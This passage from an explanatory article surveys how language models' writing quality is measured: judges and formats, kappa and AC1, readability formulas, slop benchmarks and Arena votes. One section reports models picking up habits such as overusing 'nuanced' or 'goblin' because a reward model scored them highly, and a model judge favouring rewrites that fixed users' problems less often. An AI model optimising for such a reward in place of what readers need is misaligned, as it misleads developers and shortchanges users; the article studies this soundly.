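# Measuring the Writing Quality of Language Models, and Where Users and Experts Disagree

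## What writing quality means and how a measure of it is tested

Writing quality is how well the wording, structure and style of a text serve its purpose and its readers. It is separate from whether the content is correct, since a clear, well-ordered letter can still give the wrong date. Writing quality matters more in practice now that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draft a good deal of ordinary prose. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that by late 2024 roughly 10 to 24 per cent of the text in consumer complaints, company communications, job postings and UN press releases was written with the help of such models.

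Companies that build language models need a way to tell whether a new version writes better than the old one. In mathematics or programming, they can check the answer or run the code. Prose has no such check, which is one reason why, as Chakrabarty and colleagues note, researchers have paid less attention to it. Developers rely instead on judgements by people or other programs, and must then check whether those judgements are any good.

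### The several things "good writing" can mean

People use "writing quality" to mean at least six things. Grammar is whether the sentences follow the rules of the language. Clarity is whether a reader can easily understand the meaning. Structure is the order of the parts and the links between them. Readability is how easily the intended readers can read and follow the text as a whole. Style covers word choice, rhythm, tone and voice. Fitness for purpose is whether the text does what its particular reader needs.

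A sentence can be fluent and still unclear. "The minister told the ambassador that he had lost his papers" contains no mistake, but the reader can't tell whose papers were lost. In *HighRES* (2019), a method for evaluating machine-written summaries, judges rate clarity and fluency on separate screens because a summary can sound natural and still leave the reader unsure who did what. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, use "readability" narrowly to mean the reading ease that formulas estimate. They point out that a string of very short sentences with the same structure would score well on readability but badly on fluency, which they define as how well a text flows. They also distinguish understandability, which is whether a reader can understand a text at all, from clarity, which is whether the reader can understand it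 easily.

Researchers often use several names for the same aspect of writing quality, or one name for several aspects. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft et al., 2020) reviewed published evaluations of text-generating systems and found more than 200 different terms for aspects of quality. Sorting the terms by what the judges had actually assessed left 71 criteria. Using one name for several aspects does more damage. Belz and colleagues give the example of three papers that all report "fluency". The first barely defined it, the second used it to mean correct grammar, and the third used it to mean both correct grammar and sound logic. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a scheme for evaluating explanations, reviewed fluency ratings in machine translation and found that researchers had almost never told the judges what the word meant. Two studies that both report a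 gain in fluency may therefore have measured different things.

Older theories of writing don't settle what quality means. According to *What is Good?* (2026), the rhetorical tradition since Aristotle prizes clarity, appropriateness and persuasion; literary critics prize originality, complexity and unity; and teachers of creative writing talk about voice and concrete detail. Clarity and complexity are in tension, and what is appropriate depends on the genre.

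A small example shows how much. Suppose the heating has failed in an office. One employee texts a friend who works there:

> boiler's dead again lol, no heat til thurs. bring a jumper

The same employee then writes the entry for the building's maintenance report:

> The boiler failed on Monday 2 March. An engineer will replace the pump on Thursday 5 March. The building will have no heating until then.

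Scores for grammar, formality or completeness would all favour the second version. But the friend would find it stiff and might wonder what was wrong, while the first version tells them everything they need, including what to do about it. The text message would fail just as badly in the report, because a manager who opens the file in June wouldn't know which day "thurs" was or what earlier events "again" refers to. Both texts are good, and any single scale that ranks one above the other depends on a choice of reader. Belz and colleagues build this into their taxonomy. For some criteria, such as clarity, more is better. For others, including formality, length and complexity, either more or less can be better, depending on the task.

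### Who judges, and in what format

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of judge. Chatbot users vote on answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted. Paid lay judges are readers without professional training in writing whom researchers recruit through survey platforms. They are cheap and plentiful, but they may not read carefully. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recruited 400 people to compare scientific abstracts and discarded 187 of them, most for failing test items that told them which button to press. Expert judges are writers, editors and teachers of writing, who are scarce and expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid nine professional writers 100 dollars for every ten sets of three texts they ranked. The fourth kind is programs, which range from formulas that count syllables to model judges, which are general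 language models that a researcher prompts to evaluate a text.

Studies mix expert and user judgements more than is apparent from their headline numbers. Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 4,729 judgements to test automatic judges of writing. Experts made the judgements in four of its five datasets, but 1,959 come from the fifth, which consists of votes by chatbot users. A program's overall score on the benchmark therefore reflects its agreement with both groups.

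The format matters as much as the judge. On a rating scale, the judge reads one text and gives it a number, say from 1 to 7. This allows the judge to call a text bad, but people use numbers differently, so one judge's 5 may be another's 7. The design of the scale also affects the ratings. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the number of levels offered to automated judges. For one judge, Jev, a seven-level scale lowered ratings of humour by 7.6 percentage points and a three-level scale raised ratings of relevance by 5.9. Jev still ranked the texts in almost the same order, with correlations between 0.96 and 1.0. The number of levels therefore matters little to someone who only wants a ranking, but it can change which texts reach a set pass mark.

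Ratings also bunch at the top of the scale, which leaves little room to separate good answers from better ones. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored answers from a small chatbot model on a seven-point scale. About 80 per cent of the answers scored above the midpoint, and a large share got a perfect 7.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to score a single text. With a rubric, judges know what to look for, which should bring their scores closer together, and arguments about taste move from the scoring to the writing of the list. *MENLO* (2025), a project on the quality of model output in 47 languages, has a typical five-point rubric for fluency. Its bottom level lists grammatical errors, typos, abrupt jumps between ideas, repetitive sentences and wordiness. Its marks of a strong response include varied sentence types and the effective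 use of bullet points. A response with faultless grammar and no logical order gets a single score, which doesn't show that the order was the problem. Counting bullet points as a strength is a stylistic choice that a novelist or many newspaper editors would not have made.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one instead of scoring each on a scale. This is easy even for a poem, where few people could defend a 5 over a 6, and most training on human preferences uses this format. But the choice does not record how good either text is or how far apart they are, and, according to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), it helps little in finding the best items in a large set. Above all, a judge who thinks both texts are poor cannot say so unless the researcher offers that option. Chakrabarty and colleagues complain that the usual training set-up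 does not let judges pick "neither". A "tie" button only partly solves this, because judges could use it for two excellent texts or two dreadful ones. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) adds that comparisons can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and that they are more affected than scores are by a preference for the longer answer or the one on a particular side of the screen.

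Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of answers, and the two formats gave different results in 58 per cent of 500 human comparisons. That figure overstates the conflict somewhat, since it includes every case where one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and ties are common on a seven-point scale. Judges also saw the pairs with conflicting results as closer in quality. But noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the format also changed what judges paid attention to. They tended to give denser answers higher ratings when they saw them alone, and to favour accuracy when they saw two answers side by side.

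### Reliability and validity

Researchers test a measure for reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. Validity is the degree to which the measure captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

The same can happen with prose. If two judges both choose the longer text every time, without admitting it, they will agree on every pair and their reliability will be perfect, but they will have measured length rather than writing quality.

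*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives a real example in which the judge was a model. A model rewrote faulty chatbot answers, either with or without the user's feedback about the fault. The rewrites made without the feedback fixed the fault less often, yet in most settings the judge chose them more often as the better ones. (The exception was a small rewriting model working on artificial data.) A judge choosing at random would have split its choices about evenly, so this one was consistently rewarding something other than solving the user's problem. That may have been a real virtue, perhaps smoother prose, but a developer who used the verdicts to measure helpfulness would have thrown away the better answers.

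Reliability is easier to test than validity because it needs only a second judge. Testing validity requires an outside standard. For writing, that standard could be expert judgment, user satisfaction, or an observable effect on readers, but each of these is open to dispute.

### Kappa, and where it breaks down

The obvious way to report reliability is the share of cases in which two judges agree. The trouble is that some agreement comes free. Two people who flip coins to choose between A and B will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, the most widely used statistic for the purpose, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

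kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance.

Suppose two judges each compare the same 100 pairs of texts. Both choose A in 45 pairs and both choose B in 25, so their observed agreement is (45 + 25) / 100 = 0.70. They disagree on the other 30, and each judge chooses A in 15 of those. Each judge therefore chooses A 60 times and B 40 times. If they chose at those rates without regard to the texts, we would expect both to choose A in 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of pairs and both to choose B in 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, so chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375, which means that although the judges agreed on 70% of pairs, they achieved only a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

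An agreement score of 0.375 counts as "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale and "poor" on the Fleiss scale, two commonly used sets of labels described in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013). Agreement near this level is normal for writing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures from experts who applied pass-or-fail tests to short stories. Their kappa was 0.27 for coherence, 0.39 for structure and for pacing, 0.44 for voice and 0.66 for theme. Reviewers of manuscripts averaged 0.17 across 48 studies. Pooled judgements are more consistent. When many people compared explanations in pairs, the results from one half of the data correlated with those from the other half at roughly 0.8.

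Careful judges can still have low agreement. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue in *The Reader is the Metric* that readers want different things from a text, and that averaging their scores treats a real difference as error. On that view, a low kappa between an editor and a casual reader reflects their different preferences. Other readers might also disagree with a group of five editors who have a high kappa among themselves.

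Kappa can also mislead. When one label dominates, it can be low even if judges usually agree. Suppose two judges mark each of 100 texts from a good language model as grammatical or not. Both say yes to 90 texts and they disagree on the other 10, with each judge saying yes to five. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each judge has said yes 95 times, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means the judges agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

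In real data, kappa can be at or near zero even when raters agree on most cases. Wongpakaran and colleagues had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders. In several instances, one pair agreed that nine of ten patients did not have the disorder and disagreed on the tenth, which gave a kappa of exactly 0. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials with an observed agreement of 0.842 and a kappa of 0.042. They say the problem becomes visible when around 60 per cent of cases fall under one label, which is not rare.

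The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative to kappa called AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that judges agree by luck only when at least one of them is unsure and guesses, so the estimate should not rise just because one label is common. With two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of cases that the judges gave to one of the labels. This value never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as one label becomes dominant. In the grammar example, *q* is 0.95, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

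| | 100 pairs, A or B | 100 texts, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first label | 45 | 90 |
| Both choose the second label | 25 | 0 |
| Judges split, half each way | 30 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 0.52 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.375 | −0.05 |
| Chance agreement under AC1 | 0.48 | 0.095 |
| AC1 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

Zec and colleagues go too far in concluding that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. Two judges who never read the texts and each say yes at random 95 times in 100 will agree in about 90.5 per cent of cases, and their AC1 will be about 0.9. The high AC1 correctly reflects how often their answers match, but it does not show that either judge can tell a grammatical text from an ungrammatical one. The kappa near zero was a better guide to that. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*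 also warns that the verbal labels for kappa do not carry over to AC1, although Wongpakaran and colleagues had applied them to both. The safest course for a study of writing is to print the raw counts next to whichever coefficient it uses.

### How a measure becomes a habit

A bad measure of writing quality misleads people who read the results, and it can also affect how language models write, because developers train the models on it. A chatbot starts out as a model that has learned to continue text, and its developers first tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. They then have it write several answers to each of many prompts, and people or another model rate the answers or pick the better of two. The developers usually use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores new answers in place of a person. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers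 become more likely, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. This procedure doesn't separate the qualities the judges meant to reward from others that happened to accompany them. If judges slightly prefer answers that contain a certain word, the reward model will score those answers slightly higher, and over many rounds of training the chatbot will learn to use the word more often.

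Juzek and Ward looked for evidence of this. They compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training on preferences, and found that the later version used certain words far more. The largest increase was for "nuanced", which rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then showed paid judges 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length, that differed in how many of these words they contained. Judges chose the version with more of them 52.4 per cent of the time. Training could plausibly turn a slight preference into a noticeable habit, but the evidence for the preference is weaker than the reported significance test suggests. That test treats about 4,000 choices as independent, although each judge made up to 20. The statistical model Juzek and Ward fitted to allow for this implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 per cent is only one and a half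 standard errors from an even split. In pairs where the version with more of these words contained "nuanced", judges mostly chose the other version.

Firmer evidence comes from OpenAI, which could inspect its own reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage playful language had scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The habit then appeared in answers outside that personality, and spread further when developers trained later models on model-written text.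 GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too. In the terms used above, the reward was steady enough, but it captured the use of creature words as well as playfulness.

Both cases depend on a score that reflects people's preferences, and it is not obvious whose preferences any measure of writing quality should reflect. Juzek and Ward recruited mainly in Africa, with some participants from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, while most complaints about words like "delve" have come from the Global North. Marco and colleagues found that lay readers of short fiction mostly valued readability and rich vocabulary, while experts mostly valued themes, rhetoric and how feeling develops through a story. A developer who trains a model on lay readers' votes should therefore not expect it to please experts.

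The other test is whether readers understand more from a text with a better score. Belz and colleagues note that researchers commonly measure understanding by asking readers questions about the text and counting the correct answers. A judge who marks an explanation "very clear" on a seven-point scale has reported an impression, and a reader can be quite sure a passage was clear and still answer questions about it incorrectly.

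## Counting features of the text: readability formulas and slop scores

Asking readers questions about a text is slow, because someone has to write the questions and find people to answer them. A program can count its words, sentences and syllables almost instantly, at almost no cost, and get the same totals every time. Readability formulas use such counts to estimate reading difficulty. They are much older than language models, but researchers still rely on them to evaluate machine-written summaries. More recently, people have begun to count the habits that make readers call a text "slop", a disputed label for machine-written prose that they find formulaic, inflated or empty. Both kinds of count are almost perfectly reliable, but their validity is much less certain.

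### The Flesch–Kincaid grade

One of the most widely used readability formulas gives the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A grade is a year of American schooling, so a text at grade 9 should suit a reader of 14 or 15. The formula comes from the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many of the people who used them. Estimates from the early 1970s put the average reading ability of enlisted personnel at about ninth or tenth grade. Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, had already published a popular formula. But users had to convert its "reading ease" score to a grade with a table, and nobody had checked it on military readers.

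In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975), Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues recalculated it from a comprehension test. They used a standard reading test to assign a grade to each of 531 trainees at four Navy training schools. Each trainee also took a cloze test, reading nine of 18 passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing and trying to fill the gaps. People who follow a passage can supply many of its missing words, and earlier research had found that filling 35 to 40 per cent of the gaps corresponds to scoring about 75 per cent on a multiple-choice test. A passage counted as grade 9, for example, if half the trainees who read at that grade filled at least 35 per cent of its gaps. Kincaid and colleagues then used regression to find the equation that best predicted the passages' grades from sentence length and word length.

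The grade therefore began as a rough estimate of who could follow a passage from a Navy manual. The report states that readability formulas are accurate to within one grade, but on the 18 passages used to derive its equation, the predictions missed the measured grades by about two grades on average. The formula gave a passage on rope construction a grade of 11.8, but the passage tested at 16.1. It gave a passage on when to salute a grade of 9.3, but that passage tested at 5.8, perhaps because the trainees already knew when to salute.

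A text of 100 words in five sentences, with 150 syllables, averages 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, so its grade is 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 9.9. If an editor splits the same words into ten sentences, the average falls to ten words per sentence and the grade to 6.0. By the formula, the text now suits a child nearly four years younger, although its explanations are no better.

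Splitting sentences can even make a text harder to follow. "The pump failed because the seal had worn through, so the boiler shut down" scores at grade 3.4. Splitting it into "The pump failed. The seal had worn through. The boiler shut down" lowers the score to −1.2, below the first year of school, but the reader now has to work out which event caused which.

Kincaid and colleagues knew that writers could lower a score by cutting sentences in two, but they kept sentence length in the formula because it improved the predictions. In a related formula, the share of one-syllable words alone accounted for 41.6 per cent of the variation in difficulty between passages, and adding sentence length raised this to 57.6 per cent. In ordinary manuals, long sentences tend to come with difficult material. That link weakens when someone shortens sentences to improve the score, and a developer who trained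 a language model on the score would teach it to shorten them for that purpose. The risk is greatest for programs that simplify text, where the Flesch–Kincaid grade is a common measure of success. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey of automatic measures, warns that the grade can mislead when used to judge simplified text.

### Formulas against readers' ratings

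Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight formulas with people's ratings of science summaries written for a general audience. They had reviewed 18 papers on generating such summaries automatically and found that the Flesch–Kincaid grade was the most popular measure of readability. They used an existing set of 60 summaries of ten research papers, which paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had rated for reading ease from 1 to 5, and asked five language models to rate the same summaries. The table shows how each measure correlates with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

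| Measure | What it counts, besides sentence length | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Dale–Chall | Words missing from a list of familiar words | 0.37 |
| Coleman–Liau | Letters per word | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | Syllables per word | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | Words of three or more syllables | 0.21 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | Syllables per word | 0.16 |
| Spache | Words missing from a list for young children | 0.13 |
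| Automated Readability Index | Letters per word | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | Short and long words, by syllables | −0.06 |
| Five language models | (no fixed count) | 0.45 to 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.16 means that the Flesch–Kincaid grade accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Dale–Chall accounted for about 14 per cent, and the best language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for about 31 per cent. Both Flesch formulas use word length and sentence length, but Reading Ease gives word length nearly three times as much relative weight, and it matched the ratings more closely. These results suggest that unfamiliar words troubled these readers more than long sentences did, although 60 texts are too few to be sure.

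The small dataset limits the other comparisons as well. With 60 texts, the 95 per cent margin around a correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. Llama's lead over the Flesch–Kincaid grade is statistically significant, but its lead over Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau is not. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, wrote 40 of the 60 texts, and current models write differently. About two-thirds of the ratings were 4 or 5, which left little variation for the formulas to predict. The workers also rated how easy a summary seemed, whereas the Navy trainees had to show that they could follow the passage, so a formula that predicts these ratings poorly could still predict understanding.

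The Flesch–Kincaid formula can misjudge a text in either direction. One summary describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome and explains that this is a very serious lung disease. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, but its grade is 13.9, which is college level. The long name raises the grade, and so can the explanation, because it makes the sentence longer. A medical abstract about "GCDC" has a grade of only 10.0, although it expands the abbreviation to "glycochenodeoxycholic acid" and never explains what that is. According to Cachola and colleagues, the formula favours abbreviations, which are common in technical prose, because they are short.

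The same weakness appears in averages over thousands of texts. Cachola and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid grade to rank ten collections of scientific summaries from easiest to hardest to read. It correctly ranked the collection for children first. But it ranked computer science abstracts written for experts second, ahead of all six collections that researchers use as examples of plain-language writing, while Llama ranked those abstracts last.

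The formulas' low correlation with readers' ratings also limits what they can show about language models. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected very short summaries of biomedical papers, usually a single sentence, which researchers had written as notes in the reference lists of review articles. They had five open-weight models, which anyone can download, summarise the same 35,621 abstracts. The models were given five examples and, for each abstract, the length of the human summary as a guide. Every model's summaries scored as harder to read, on average, than the human ones on all seven formulas in the study. They also scored as harder than the original abstracts, except that the summaries by Meta's Llama 4 scored as slightly easier on Dale–Chall. The average Flesch–Kincaid grade was 15.3 for the human summaries, 16.2 for the abstracts and between 18.1 and 23.8 for the models'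 summaries.

Longer sentences account for much of the gap for at least one model. OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged about 38 words per sentence, and the human authors about 22. Each extra word adds 0.39 of a grade, so sentence length accounts for roughly six of the eight and a half grades between them. Lyu and Ke suggest that the models also used too much jargon, but they did not measure jargon directly. Their closest measure was a count of names of people, places, organisations and the like, and four of the five models used fewer of these per 100 words than the human authors. Some of the averages are hard to interpret because a few outputs ran to thousands of words.

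No readers rated these summaries. The models' summaries were probably harder to read, since Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau, the two formulas that agreed best with readers in the earlier test, gave results in the same direction as the other formulas. How much harder is much less certain. A biologist who already knows the terms could find only a modest difference between summaries scored eight grades apart.

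### What people mean by slop

Many complaints about chatbot prose have little to do with reading difficulty. An answer can be very easy to read and still be repetitive, vague or beside the point. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology what they meant by slop, and sorted the answers under three headings:

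- Information utility covers density, or how much a text conveys for its length, and relevance to the question or task.
- Information quality covers factual errors and bias, which here includes the absence of a point of view where the text needs one.
- Style quality covers repetition and formulaic structure, poor coherence, and problems of tone, including wordiness, unnatural phrasing and needlessly difficult words.

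Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some written by people and some by models, and short answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text as a whole was slop and then marked the passages that showed any of these faults.

The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. For the 55 texts that all three read, kappa between pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, and for the news articles alone from −0.15 to 0.29. AC1, which is less sensitive to how rare a label is, was also low, reaching at most 0.21 over all the texts and 0.42 for news. Shaib and colleagues attribute the low kappa values partly to the rarity of the slop label, since a rare label can lower kappa even when raters mostly agree. But the label was not very rare, as the editors applied it to about 36 per cent of texts.

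They agreed more about which passages were weak. Between 64 and 80 per cent of what one editor marked overlapped with what another had marked, depending on the pair. These figures are somewhat too high, because the calculation counts text as perfect agreement when neither editor marked it, and because one editor marked two to three times as many passages as the others. Still, experienced editors often seem able to identify the same bad sentence, even when they disagree about whether it spoils the article.

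The faults associated with the "slop" label also depended on the kind of text. Editors tended to call a news article slop when it was wordy, off-topic, badly organised or wrong in tone. For short answers to search queries, factual errors and poor structure best predicted the label. A score that gave the same weights to every genre would not reflect these differences.

Shaib and colleagues tried to predict whether an editor would call a text slop from counts of many features, including word length, repetition and sentence structure. Their best model used only grammatical features, such as how deeply clauses are nested. Given one text that an editor had called slop and one that an editor had not, it would score the first higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Three of the five faults most closely linked to the slop label had no reliable automatic measure.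 Three language models given the editors' guide agreed with the editors no better than chance. These results are poor, but the editors disagreed with each other so much that no program could have matched them.

### SlopBench: four counts and a composite

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, avoided the argument over the label by counting only surface habits. They work at Slashy, which sells an email program with AI features and chooses models for it, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They wrote 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay, across emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat. Eighteen models attempted each task up to ten times, producing 19,928 texts. The repetition is the best part of the design, because no one can tell from a single reply that a model starts every reply the same way.

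SlopBench has four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more of the habit.

| Measure | What the program counts | Standard of comparison | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Words above the task's upper limit | A limit that Roongta and colleagues set | 0.35 |
| Repeated openers | Attempts that start with the same five words | The model's other attempts at the task | 0.30 |
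| Paragraph rhythm | Variation in paragraph length | Human writing from before ChatGPT | 0.20 |
| Stock constructions | Sixteen words, phrases and patterns | Human writing from before ChatGPT | 0.15 |

A 150-word reply to a task with a 100-word limit is 50 per cent too long, and a model that exceeds limits by that much on average scores 50 for length. Replies below the limit get no penalty. For openers, the program finds the share of the ten attempts that start with the most common first five words, then subtracts the one in ten that would remain if no two attempts started alike. If seven of the ten share an opener, the score is 100 × (0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 67. A model scores 50 for rhythm if its paragraphs vary half as much in length as those in human emails. For stock constructions, each phrase scores 0 if the model uses it no more often than people do and 100 if it uses it at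 least three times as often, and the program averages the scores across phrases.

The composite score is the weighted sum of the four measures. Roongta and colleagues chose the weights rather than deriving them from readers' judgements. They published the weights, measures and results together, so nobody outside the team can confirm that they set the weights before seeing the results.

Several of the measures worked badly in practice. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst score for length because three replies of more than 2,000 words to a request for 25 to 70 words raised its average, although its typical reply was well under the limit. The rhythm measure distinguished the models only in email, because the essay and social media collections had no usable paragraph breaks and every model scored 0 in workplace chat.

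The typical model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did, although popular lists of chatbot words include such phrases. The em dash was the only stock construction with a large gap between models and people in every kind of text. Models used between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, and people used almost none. But the human writing consisted of old Enron emails, blog posts, tweets from around 2009 and messages from a chat service, where few people would bother to type a dash. A comparison with magazine articles might have given quite different results.

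### How little of the ranking survived

Mistral Large had the highest, and therefore worst, composite score at 40.6, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 35.6. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest, at 21.1. Roongta and colleagues then recalculated the ranking with 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large ranked worst in 97 per cent of them and Kimi K2.6 best in 58 per cent, but none reproduced the full original order. They also redrew the sample of tasks 500 times to see how much the ranking depended on which tasks were used. Only Mistral Large kept a definite place, while DeepSeek V4 Pro could have been anywhere from eighth to eighteenth.

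The order is unstable because models have different habits. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never exceeded the length limits, with a score of 2.7, but scored 72.3 for repeated openers. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated its openers least of all the models but had the worst score for length. Which of them writes more slop depends on which habit annoys the reader more and on the genre. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score in email and workplace chat and the second worst in social media posts. Slashy's own website combines the counts differently and adds votes from visitors, and its ranking correlates at only 0.21 with the paper's.

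Three further checks failed to confirm the order. The first measured lexical diversity, or how far a text runs before its vocabulary starts to repeat. Every model scored higher than the human texts in every genre, including email, where human and model texts were of similar length. If slop meant a poor vocabulary, the models would have scored lower. Roongta and colleagues dropped the measure because it would have ranked the human authors worst. A text with a varied vocabulary can still be repetitive in other ways. Mistral Large, for example, had about average diversity but by far the worst score for openers.

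They also ran 18 of the texts through Pangram, a commercial program that detects machine-written text. It correctly labelled all of them 100 per cent AI-generated, but a detector that gives every text the same score cannot rank the models that wrote them. With only 18 texts, the result shows little about how Pangram's scores vary in general.

The crowd vote was the only check that involved readers. Visitors to a website saw two replies to the same task, without the models' names, and chose the sloppier one or marked both. If the composite score captured what readers notice, models with higher scores should have done worse in the vote. The correlation was in the right direction but close to zero, at −0.115, with a margin from −0.55 to 0.37. The vote was too noisy to settle the matter. When Roongta and colleagues simulated a vote between 18 equally sloppy models, 15 of the 18 real ratings fell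 within the range that contained 90 per cent of the simulated ones. More votes alone would not have reduced the noise, because the site used Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts a score after each game, and with the site's settings the ratings keep fluctuating by about the same amount however many votes are cast.

### What counts are good for

The one firm result in SlopBench is that, on average, about nine in ten of Mistral Large's attempts at a task started with the same five words. Roongta and colleagues checked whether greetings and headings explained this, since an email to someone called Carol ought to start with "Hi Carol", but removing them lowered the score only from 91.2 to 90.0. A developer can act on a finding this specific and easily repeat the count on the next version of the model. The rise of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers was similarly specific, so OpenAI could measure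 it. Counting works well once someone has noticed a habit and decided that it is a fault.

A reader still has to make that decision. "A very serious lung disease" adds five words to the summary of the breath test, and a formula that counts words treats them like any other five, although a reader who has never heard of the syndrome needs them more than anything else in the sentence. All of these counts can also miss padding. In an example from the guide that Shaib and colleagues gave their editors, someone asks how to improve their marathon time and is told that running is good for the heart, the mood and the waistline. The answer is a single grammatical sentence with no stock phrases, so SlopBench would not flag it unless the model kept starting its answers that way, but the runner would see at once that it doesn't answer the question.

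## Votes by chatbot users

Another way to judge an answer is to ask the person who requested it. Arena, a public website, does this on a large scale. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected data on about two million of these votes for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which calls Arena the de facto standard for comparing language models.

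Each vote applies to the whole answer. Someone who asks for a program will probably prefer one that runs to one with a better explanation. Someone who asks about a tax rule may choose the answer that seems more accurate. Arena tags its votes by category, so it can rank models on creative writing alone. But explanations and summaries appear in every category, mixed in with questions of fact. A high score shows that users prefer a model's answers, and good writing is only one possible reason.

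### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would use each model's share of wins, but a model can win often just because it met weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which turns many pairwise comparisons into one strength score per competitor. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

probability that A beats B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A program searches for the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A has a strength of 16 and model B a strength of 9, A should win 16 / (16 + 9), or 64 per cent, of the votes between them.

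Leaderboards usually convert strengths to points on a scale borrowed from chess, where the same formula becomes

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

With a lead of 100 points, A's chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), which is again 64 per cent. Only the difference between the two scores affects this chance, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change it.

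| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A lead that looks large in a ranking can be small in practice. A model 20 points ahead of another still loses 47 of every 100 votes between the two.

The rating model also predicts results for pairs of language models that users have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair thoroughly. The predictions depend on the assumption that one number per model is enough to predict its results, which people can check against the votes.

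### Where one score per model fails

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and found that votes between related models were more lopsided than the models' scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of the 7,797 votes between them that were not ties. The two models' results against other models implied only 60.3 per cent.

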